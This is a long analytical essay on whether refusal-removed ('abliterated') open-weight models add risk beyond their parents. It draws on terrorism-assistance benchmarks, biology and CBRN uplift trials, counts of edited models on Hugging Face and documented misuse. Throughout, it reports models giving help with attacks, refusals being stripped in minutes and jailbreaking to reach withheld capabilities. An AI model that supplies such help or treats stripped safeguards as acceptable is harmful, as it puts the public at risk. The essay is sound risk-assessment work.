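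The testers graded each reply against what a competent person could have found through web searches in a similar time. This comes closer to measuring counterfactual uplift than the FAR.AI measure does, because an answer that only repeats a public web page gets little credit. They also weighted the help by its severity, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026).

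DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that 32% of the models' replies gave meaningful help beyond an ordinary search. That figure includes replies from the two edited models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model got the same number of prompts and nearly all of the edited models' replies counted as useful, the other 25 models still gave useful help about 27% of the time, even though they were supposed to refuse.

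The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content. A tester who looks for an apology in the first line would count those replies as refusals, which would understate the parent's compliance and make the safety gap look wider than it is.

How often a parent model refuses depends on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting hold of firearms. An edit therefore removes much more protection for explosives than for the other subjects. A tester who asked only about explosives would overestimate the edit's effect on requests about knives.

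The gap between the parent and the edited copy also depends on what the user claims to be doing. When the testers presented the same request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. In the invented example, where the parent's accuracy is 70%, that increase raises the parent's score from 0.12 to 0.29 and shrinks the gap from 0.53 to 0.35. Removing the refusals makes the most difference to people who say plainly what they want, since those who lie about their purpose already get more help from the parent.

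### The second edition

The benchmark's second edition, from October 2026, is much larger. Tech Against Terrorism tested 162 models with 627 requests and ranked 134 of the models, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that models gave usable answers to a self-declared terrorist just under 2% of the time and to a self-declared researcher 16.9% of the time. These rates are far below the pilot's, but the models and requests have changed, so the drop doesn't show that refusals improved.

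Each model gets a score out of 100 for how consistently it refuses, with more weight on the more serious subjects. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 and an abliterated version scored about 3. FAR.AI had tested the same original model with different requests and a different grading method, and found that compliance in biology went from almost zero to 98%. The agreement between two such different tests is decent evidence that the change is real and doesn't depend on one choice of prompts.

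All 13 edited models failed the second edition. That result is less informative than it sounds, because the test is very strict. One complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject is enough to fail a model, and so is a score below 90. With invented numbers, a model that slipped on one such request in 200 would have a 63% chance of failing a set of 200:

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$$

Three in five of the ranked models failed, and most of those had their refusals intact. LBC reports that only two passed, both from Anthropic. Falcon3-7B, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates, scored 99 and did not pass. Such a strict pass mark may suit a government deciding which chatbots to trust, but someone comparing an edited model with its parent needs the scores.

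Those scores measure willingness and severity, not whether the answers would work, and a weak model can produce 20 numbered steps that are mostly useless. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many but told CBS News that "abliterated" shouldn't be equated with "harmful", since some refusals also block legitimate work. That is a fair criticism of any test made up entirely of harmful requests, including FAR.AI's, because such a test can detect the harmful answers an edit makes available but can't weigh them against the useful answers the parent model refused to give.

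Running such a test on a particular copy need not be expensive. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, told CBS News that his organization can run its benchmark for $500.

Measuring whether the help would change what an attacker can do is harder and would require trials with people. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI may give attackers information faster but is unlikely to make their attacks more successful. Hadley accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information without AI. He worries more about people who lacked the time or ability to look for it, and about a chatbot that coaches them as they go.

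## Measuring how much a model helps people

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Researchers recruit people like the users they worry about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time, and the people who score the results shouldn't know who had the model.

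People who choose to use AI may already be more motivated or more skilled than those who don't. Random assignment tends to even out these differences, especially in large groups.

Uplift is the difference in success rate between people who have a model and people who don't, so measuring it requires a comparison group. In a 2025 laboratory trial, 69% of novices with access to AI kept human cells healthy through three rounds of growth, compared with 55% of novices without it, a difference of 14 percentage points.

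Researchers express that difference in several ways. If $p_M$ is the success rate with the model and $p_C$ the rate without it, they may report

$$p_M - p_C \qquad\qquad \frac{p_M}{p_C} \qquad\qquad \frac{p_M/(1-p_M)}{p_C/(1-p_C)}$$

which are the difference in rates, the risk ratio and the odds ratio. For the cells, these come to 14 percentage points, 1.25 and 1.8. They all describe the same result, so anyone comparing trials has to check which one the researchers used.

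### Eight weeks at the bench

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models. It was unclear whether novices could use that sort of help to do lab work successfully. Earlier hands-on studies had been small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one of them, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

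*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Everyone took a four-hour class in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

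The participants came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. The AI group could use ordinary websites and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The researchers blocked all known AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could ask people outside the trial for help.

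Both groups attempted five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the virus doesn't cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff shuffled the two groups' samples before testing so the testers couldn't tell which group a sample came from.

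The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The table gives the AI group's success rate minus the internet group's, in percentage points:

| Task | Difference | 95% interval |
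|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 | −8.6 to +16.9 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 | −1.8 to +28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | −14.9 to +9.2 |
| Producing the virus | +6.3 | −5.2 to +17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | −5.6 to +13.4 |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to +6.9 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. That result deserves some caution because leaving out people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment creates, and because the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the added chance of a false positive.

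So few people finished the core tasks that Hong's team pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. The team estimated that people with AI would succeed at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as often as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison, though it uses much more of the data.

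The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. But it fits the other signs of a modest benefit, such as the median time to success in growing cells, which was 31 days with AI and 45 without.

The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells but much worse at DNA assembly, where they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group first requested DNA materials sooner than the internet group but was no better at requesting the correct ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI lost some confidence in it, while the people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

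### Whether the models could refuse

Hong and colleagues state that the models had no "safety classifiers" enabled. These are filters outside the model, so disabling them doesn't remove the model's refusals. Hong and colleagues don't mention refusals when describing the models, but the refusals were probably still in place, since the participants used the companies' released models, not edited copies.

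The refusals probably made little difference, because a model has no obvious reason to refuse a novice who asks how to keep a common line of cells alive. So in practice, the trial compared the internet alone with models that were mostly willing to help.

The trial gives some support to defenders of edited models. If mid-2025 models that were willing to answer gave novices only modest help with lab work, an edited copy with similar knowledge would probably have helped no more. In the harm sum, the trial is evidence about $u_g$, the value of a useful answer, but provides almost none about $a_g$, the chance of getting one, because the parent model would have answered these questions too.

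The support also weakens as models improve. The best open models have probably passed o3 in general ability by now, and Hong's team warns against using its results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

### Plans and computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that people can finish at a computer. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 could program, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work on longer problems with or without AI.

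The novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% without AI, or about three and a half times as high. On a test of practical virology, novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%.

The exception was a long virology design problem, on which people with AI scored 53% and people without it 58%. The researchers had given all participants the main scientific paper on the method, which they suspect removed most of AI's advantage. If so, AI helped largely by finding and explaining the right source.

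*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested whether an unreleased model helped people write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 527 participants had little training in the relevant science. For each type of weapon, some wrote a plan with the internet alone, some wrote one with the model, and some wrote one without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

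The team counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and came to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met that standard. Yet the experts rated the model's help as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones. Measuring only the quality of the model's help would have missed the difference in uplift between the two fields.

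Some developers have run their own, smaller trials. Anthropic tested how much its models helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, and Gupta and colleagues list the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Claude 4 trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections. They also say that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as eight to ten people, so the two figures are probably less precise than two decimal places imply.

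The research organization RAND compared biological attack plans written by teams with and without AI and found no significant difference in quality. But the study had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. Neither this result nor Anthropic's later positive results can establish how much a 2026 model would help.

### Why bench work gives smaller effects

When the task is to answer a question or write a plan, a model can produce the finished product and the person can hand it in. In Zhang's study, models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so some participants would have done better by copying the model's answer. A person doing laboratory work can't just copy an answer, because they still have to handle the cells without contaminating them.

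*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, similarly distinguishes access to information from the skill to use it. Laboratory workers learn much of that skill by watching and practicing. A chatbot can describe what healthy cells look like, but a video can show them, which may be why Hong's participants preferred YouTube.

The review also suggests that uplift depends on what the user already knows, and that experts may use AI to work in neighboring fields. The novices in Hong's study often couldn't tell when a model had given them the wrong DNA sequence. A trained chemist new to biology might notice more of the mistakes and get much more out of the same model. We therefore can't learn much from these trials about such people, who may be among the more dangerous users of an edited copy.

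A different weakness of written plans is that nobody carries them out, so Amazon's graders had to estimate whether each one would work. Zhang's participants wrote longer answers with more step-by-step lists when they had AI, and a grader may give such a plan more credit than it deserves. A planning trial could therefore exaggerate uplift. It could also understate uplift, because it doesn't measure the help a model gives when something goes wrong while carrying out the plan.

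### Llama 2 beside an altered copy

None of these trials compared a parent model with an edited copy. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), from Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closer in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They gave 17 people two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B to use side by side. They called the parent, Meta's safety-trained chat model, "Base". The other, "Spicy", was a copy that other people had trained to answer without refusing.

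The 17 participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in biology. They pretended to be bioterrorists trying to obtain a historical influenza virus, and the organizers told them to make their intentions obvious. Eleven followed that instruction closely. The parent model refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered copy nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics.

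No participant obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one came very close. All but one participant said the altered copy was much more helpful. The organizers concluded from their own tests that the parent had the same capabilities, but that getting at them took laborious jailbreaking. This is good evidence that refusals can matter even when both models have the same knowledge.

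The experiment by Gopal and colleagues isn't evidence that the altered copy made anyone more likely to succeed. Every participant used both the copy and the original model, so there was no separate group to show what people would have achieved with the original alone. One participant even used advice from the altered copy to get around the original's refusals. There was also no group limited to the internet, and Gopal and colleagues acknowledge that online sources and scientific papers contained enough information to map out several routes to the virus.

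The altered copy also had extra training on virology papers. The team found that this didn't noticeably improve its accuracy or abilities, but the comparison would have been cleaner without it. The organizers also asked people to announce that they were terrorists, which real attackers would presumably be less likely to do. This made the parent's refusals look as strong as possible. The organizers did this to imitate a future model with nearly perfect refusals.

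### A trial of the parent and the edited copy

To test whether an edited model is more dangerous than its parent, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use one or the other. Both groups should have the internet and be free to rephrase their questions, lie about their purpose or give up on the model. A third group with only the internet would show how much of the edited copy's help people could already get from the parent. Suppose, for illustration, that 6% of people succeed with only the internet, 7% with the parent and 10% with the edited copy. The edited copy then raises the success rate by four percentage points over the internet alone, and three of those points come from removing the refusals.

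Nobody appears to have published a trial that measures how removing a model's refusals changes how much it helps people. Trials on hacking don't measure this either. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial with 157 people, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned. It measured the effect of access to AI, not of removing a model's refusals.

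Amazon came closest, but it added protections rather than removing them. After finding uplift for radiological weapons, the company trained its model to resist the requests that had produced the uplift and updated the filter around the model. When it tested again, it reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This suggests that protections can reduce the help people get. But Gupta and colleagues give no figures for the second test, and Amazon changed the model and the filter together, so their effects can't be separated. The model could also have fallen just below the thresholds while still providing much of the uplift.

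A trial of a model with its refusals removed would need to record what stopped each request, because a hosting company's filter could make the edited model and the original look equally safe. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested protections for biology assistants on a fixed set of questions. The model provider's own blocking improved the separation of hazardous requests from legitimate ones by 55.3 points. Of two extra controls, one reduced it by 4.3 points and the other had no effect.

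In Zhang's study, every participant with AI used models that still had their safeguards. In their written responses, 89.6% of these participants gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use of this kind. That conclusion is too strong, because no group used the same models without safeguards, and people who met a refusal may not have mentioned it. But if it is right, a copy with its refusals removed would have added little on those tasks, which is roughly what defenders of such copies claim.

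There is also an ethical difficulty, because a task has to be dangerous enough for the parent model to refuse, but researchers shouldn't teach volunteers to do dangerous things. Researchers could instead train a model to refuse questions about a harmless laboratory technique and compare it with a copy that answers them. Rathi and Radford have already trained small models to refuse medical questions, so this is feasible. Such a trial could measure how much refusals hold people back, although people might give up more easily on a harmless exercise than on something they badly wanted to do.

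### What "no significant difference" means

Hong's trial compared AI with the internet, not an edited model with its parent, so its main result doesn't support a defense of an edited copy. The group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it, but this doesn't show that AI added nothing.

A significance test asks whether the data would be surprising if the model made no difference. When they wouldn't be, the researchers have failed to detect an effect. The effect may be absent, or the trial may have been too small to find it. A confidence interval shows which effects the data leave open. For two groups with success rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

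$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76, the formula gives a difference of −1.4 points, give or take 7.5, so the interval runs from about −9 to +6 points. The formula is crude when successes are this rare. The published interval, which uses a better method, runs from −9.9 to +6.9. Both intervals include a six-point rise, which would nearly double the internet group's success rate of 6.6%.

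The trial was small for its purpose because the work was harder than anyone expected. Hong's team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The team calculates that, at the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. A nonsignificant result leaves the same kind of uncertainty, so a publisher cannot cite it as proof that an edited copy is safe.

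### How many people a trial would need

A trial cannot rule out every increase in the success rate, however small. To support the claim that an edited copy adds no danger, researchers must therefore choose the smallest increase that would matter, $\delta$, before the trial. They then test whether the copy raises the success rate by less than $\delta$.

Suppose that 6% of people succeed with the parent and that the edited copy truly makes no difference. The researchers want to rule out a rise of five points, to 11%. They accept a 5% chance of wrongly ruling it out if the rise is real, and they want an 80% chance of ruling it out if there is no rise at all. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

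$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.645+0.842)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94 \times 6.185}{0.05^2} \approx 280$$

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and 80% the researchers chose. Two groups of 280 make 560 people, more than three and a half times as many as Hong's team recruited. With groups the size of Hong's, the researchers would have only about a 37% chance of ruling out the five-point rise, even if the edit made no difference.

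The numbers grow quickly as the margin shrinks, because $\delta$ is squared:

| Largest rise the trial should rule out | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 70 |
| 5 points | 280 |
| 2 points | about 1,740 |
| 1 point | about 7,000 |

A margin of five percentage points is generous. If 1,000 people attempted something with a 6% chance of success, it would allow up to 50 extra successes. That might be tolerable for minor vandalism, but nobody would accept it for a biological attack. For the worst harms, the acceptable margin is so small that no laboratory trial could show that the increase falls within it. The claim would have to rest on other evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

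A margin in a trial doesn't translate directly into real attacks, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future version of Hong's trial with only a doubling in the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they thought laboratory skill was one of several obstacles. These forecasts are judgments rather than measurements, but choosing the margin requires a judgment of this kind.

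Researchers can use fewer people if they score partial progress instead of counting only complete successes. Suppose graders mark each attempt out of 100 and the marks have a standard deviation of 20. Ruling out an average rise of ten marks would take about 50 people per group, with the same chances of error as before. But marks measure the danger less directly than complete successes do, because a rise of ten marks could mean that more attackers would succeed, or only that they would fail at a later step.

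## Estimating how many people a refusal would have stopped

A trial can measure how much a model's help benefits the people who get it, but not how many of them would have gone without that help if the only model they had tried had refused. The do-it-yourself argument, that a ready-made edited copy adds nothing when anyone could remove the refusals themselves, depends on this number.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with some harm and it refuses. Of these, 700 give up. Another 250 would use an edited model if somebody had already made one, but wouldn't make their own. The remaining 50 get around the refusal themselves, by editing the model or rewording the request until it answers. So 50 people get help before anyone publishes an edited copy, and 300 do afterwards. A second copy that is equally good and equally easy to use would help almost nobody new, because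 the 250 people who wanted a ready-made model already have one.

The argument is therefore right about the second copy but wrong about the first, because it assumes that everyone who could remove a model's refusals would do so. Nearly all of the 250 people probably could. In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, published in The Irish Times, the Financial Times reports removing the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. But someone who has just been refused may not know that tools for removing refusals exist, or may not care enough to look for them.

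Easier tools do make the argument stronger. If 200 of those 250 people would use a simple enough tool, 250 people in total would manage without a ready-made copy, and the first such copy would add only 50. Much of the added risk would then come from the tool.

The same reasoning works for any kind of release. Let $M(c)$ be the number of people who will put up with an amount of effort $c$ to get an answer. If the easiest existing route takes effort $c_{\text{old}}$ and a new release offers one that takes $c_{\text{new}}$, the number of people it adds is

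$$M(\min(c_{\text{old}}, c_{\text{new}})) - M(c_{\text{old}})$$

This number is zero unless finding and running an edited copy is easier than managing alone. In the example, $M$ is 50 for the effort of managing alone and 300 for that of finding and running a copy. Nobody appears to have measured $M$ for any real harm. A company that runs a chatbot could count the users who drop a subject after a refusal, but it couldn't see which of them went to another model. Most of the available evidence is about how many edited copies exist and how often people download them.

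### How many copies there are

Several groups have counted edited models on Hugging Face. WXXI News published a count, from a National Public Radio report, of models edited with one popular method. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann gave the Financial Times his own figures for models made with his tool. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the site for words such as "uncensored". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, also traced which models and training data each model came from, which let them find uncensored models that can't be identified by name. The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, had GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results into original edits, repackaged copies and false matches. CBS News reports the largest count, which covers pages that advertise a model as uncensored or without safeguards.

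| Source | Date of the count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | 2026 | Over 6,000 models, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | 2026 | Over 3,500 models and 13 million downloads |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 pages and 43.1 million downloads |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 models |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 pages, including 3,471 original edits |
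| CBS News | September 2026 | Over 29,000 pages |

The totals measure different things, so comparing them over time doesn't give a growth rate. Many of the pages also hold the same model as another page. In the 10a Labs survey, 8,164 pages were compressed copies of edited models that other people had repackaged to run on ordinary computers, an average of 2.4 per original.

Five of the ten most downloaded "uncensored" models in Lin and colleagues' total are pretrained models that never had refusals to remove, including the top one, which has 20 million downloads. The five account for about 50 million of the roughly 179 million downloads that the paper's average implies. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which probably added some storytelling models whose makers had no particular interest in refusals. His search would also have missed edited copies with uninformative names and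 descriptions.

10a Labs provides better evidence of growth because it counted in the same way throughout. It found about 89 new original edits a month in the 22 months before Weidmann released his tool in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts that had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

About 1,000 accounts have published an original edit, and 61% of them published only one, while people have downloaded edited copies tens of millions of times. Weidmann's own figures work out to about 3,700 downloads per model made with his tool. Some people must edit models privately, and no survey can count them. But downloads outnumber published edits by so much that most people who use an edited model are probably using one that somebody else edited.

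### From downloads to people

Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and Sokhansanj points out that someone may download a model again to run it on a new machine or a newly rented server. A hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. In his survey, 837 of the pages had no download figure.

The totals are also less striking when compared with those of ordinary models. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of edited models across more than 8,000 pages, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single unedited model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Twenty accounts accounted for 85.8% of the downloads of edited models. The other 1,283 shared about 6 million, or fewer than 5,000 each on average. This supports the view that one more copy from an unknown publisher makes little difference.

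Downloads say even less about what people intend to do. An estimate of how many users want help with a serious crime would have to be something like

$$\frac{\text{downloads}}{\text{downloads per person}} \times \text{share of people with that aim}$$

If each person accounts for 100 of Weidmann's 13 million downloads and one person in 1,000 wants help with a serious crime, then 130 people want such help. If each person accounts for five downloads and one in 20 wants such help, the number is 130,000. Both pairs of ratios are invented, but no published survey rules out either. Even a good estimate would include people who could have managed without a ready-made copy.

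Users' requests are easiest to observe when someone else runs the model. The nonprofit AI Forensics studied the most popular image tools on Hugging Face and also set up its own there. Its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person, and 95% targeted women. These figures describe users of image tools. Users of an edited language model may want quite different things, and many may just be tired of refusals.

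### Documented misuse

It is hard to track how people use models on home computers, and Casper and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to managing the risks of open models. Most of what outsiders know about misuse comes from people's public statements, advertisements and published software.

Self-reports are the weakest evidence. WXXI News reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found a claim by a member of a pro-ISIS chat room that he had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Nothing in the report confirms that he used an edited model, that its answer was correct or that he took the plan any further. Several X users also said they had made pornography with edited models, which may have harmed nobody.

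Lin and colleagues found firmer evidence of criminal interest. They searched three underground forums and identified 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced members gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own versions of WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals. So a criminal who lacks the skill to set up a model may still know where to find someone to teach them. WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early pretrained model, so its makers would have had no refusals to remove.

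Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications and 229 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models. Some of the applications offered sexual role-play involving children. In its later survey, 10a Labs found 1,643 such programs on GitHub and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing guardrails. It classified the rest as ambiguous.

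Code like this shows what a programmer wanted to build, but it may have no users. The 1,643 programs had about 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks) in total, or about seven each. Some of the malicious programs may be abandoned experiments.

There is very little evidence of terrorist use. CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which has every reason to look for it, found only one extremist chatbot. This is mildly reassuring, but a terrorist who ran a model on his own laptop would leave little for such an organization to find unless police seized the laptop and published what was on it.

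The best-documented harm comes from modified open-weight image models, which Casper and colleagues report have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Each image is itself the harm, and investigators can find it and often work out how it was made. Advice from a language model leaves no such trace in a fraud or a stabbing. None of these sources links a completed fraud, hack or violent crime to an answer that a parent model would have refused.

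### Easier ways to use an edited model

The 10a Labs survey suggests that the number of edited models did not determine how much people used them. New GitHub programs that use edited models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the rise sped up in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models that followed the release of Weidmann's tool.

10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, a program that downloads a model from its own catalog and runs it with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the programs, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in only 14%. Dolphin, a family of edited models, powers 30% of the programs, mainly because Ollama's catalog includes it by default. The timing alone doesn't prove that Ollama caused the growth. But a large share of these programmers chose the edited model that was easiest to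 install, even though they could have chosen from thousands. People with less skill presumably care about convenience even more.

Both sides can use this finding. Hundreds of extra edited models a month don't seem to have produced a matching rise in programs that use them, so another upload to Hugging Face probably adds little risk. Making an existing model easier to run may add much more.

A hosted service removes nearly all the remaining effort. Abliteration.ai, whose launch SC Media covered in September 2026, offers an edited version of GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI ranked as the best open model that autumn. The most common edited models are much smaller, with 41% of those in the 10a Labs survey having between 3 and 8 billion weights, the size that runs most easily on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. The service therefore gives people without special equipment a far more capable model than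 they could run at home.

Venice.ai has sold access to edited models for longer. It commissioned one, with a reported refusal rate of 2.2%, from the creator of the Dolphin family. It charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used either Venice's service or the model it commissioned, including at least one imitation of WormGPT. 10a Labs also found 110 programs that mention a connection to Telegram. Someone who uses an edited model through a Telegram bot doesn't need to install anything beyond a messaging app.

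In the invented example, suppose 150 of the 700 people who give up at a refusal would ask the same question on another website. A hosted service then raises the number who get help from 300 to 450, even though the edited model it runs has been on Hugging Face for months. Harm may not rise as much as the number of people helped, because a person planning something serious may prefer a model they can use without being watched. According to SC Media, Abliteration.ai lets customers set up their own moderation and says it is working on preventing violence. Without good identity checks, though, a banned user could return.

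Publicity can have a similar effect. In October 2026 the YouTuber PewDiePie presented Ajax, an AI model for home computers that he made by removing the refusals from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B with Weidmann's tool. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* describes it as part of an assistant that searches the web and handles email and calendars. Few viewers who install it will want help with a crime. But some would never have searched for an edited model, and if one of them later asks a dangerous question in a bad moment, Ajax may answer it. PewDiePie says that Ajax isn't designed to give dangerous instructions and that he set the limit at harm to oneself or others, but it is unclear how well the model keeps to that limit.

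### When a later copy counts as a first

The second copy in the example adds almost nothing because it is equal to the first, but real copies often aren't equal. Sokhansanj gave a set of unsafe prompts to 20 edited models and five unedited ones. The edited models answered 74.1% of the prompts on average, and the unedited ones 18.8%, but individual edited models ranged from 35% to 96%. One unedited model answered 41%, more than the edited model that answered the fewest. If the only edited copy of a parent model still refuses most requests, or writes badly, publishing a better one gives people help they didn't have.

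The difference is larger when the parent model is more capable. A model's capability sets what the Combating Terrorism Center calls the outer limit of its help, and making more edited copies of an old model does not raise that limit.

Suppose that a useful answer from the old model raises a person's chance of success by one percentage point, and that a new parent model's answers would raise it by three. All these numbers are invented too. As before, 50 of the 1,000 people manage alone and 250 use ready-made copies:

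| Situation | Expected extra successes |
|---|---|
| Old model, no ready-made copy | 50 × 1% = 0.5 |
| First edited copy of the old model | 300 × 1% = 3 |
| Second, equal copy of the old model | 3 |
| New model released, no ready-made copy of it | 50 × 3% + 250 × 1% = 4 |
| First edited copy of the new model | 300 × 3% = 9 |
| Second, equal copy of the new model | 9 |

The first edited copy of the old model adds 2.5 successes. The first edited copy of the new model adds five, even though the same 300 people were already getting help, because 250 of them have only the old model's advice until somebody publishes that copy. Thousands of edited copies of older models may exist by then, but they don't change the estimate.

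Someone who publishes this first copy has one good reply left, which is that others would have done it within days. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. CBS News reports that edited versions of popular open-weight models appear in less than three days, and that copies of one Alibaba model were online within a day. If the 1,000 people in the example ask for help evenly over a year, a copy that arrives three days before the next one adds only

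$$5 \times \frac{3}{365} \approx 0.04$$

successes. For a single hobbyist working on a popular model, this is probably the best version of the do-it-yourself argument. It needs a real second publisher, though, and it is weaker for a large or obscure model that few people can or want to edit. It also leaves the five extra successes in place, whoever publishes first.

A Tech Against Terrorism report, covered by The National, calls edited models "a proliferation problem". The phrase describes the spread of copies well, since 10a Labs found 1,800 repackaged versions of the 192 originals from one publisher, huihui-ai. It describes the effect of each copy less well, because once a few good copies of a model exist, the number of copies can grow tenfold while the number of people who get help hardly changes.

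Whether a newer parent model makes its first edited copy more dangerous also depends on the type of harm. A small model from 2024 could already write a convincing threatening letter, so an edited copy of a 2026 model probably adds little for a blackmailer who has the older one. But an edited copy of the newest model could give the same person hacking abilities that no earlier copy had, unless the parent already helps with attacks, as GLM-5.2 does. In that case, the parent's release counts as the first copy.

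## Harms that refusals prevent when the knowledge is already common

Nearly everyone knows how to threaten somebody, so a blackmailer is limited mostly by how many letters he can write in a day. A biological weapon is hard to produce because few people know how to make a dangerous pathogen, and fewer still have the laboratory skill.

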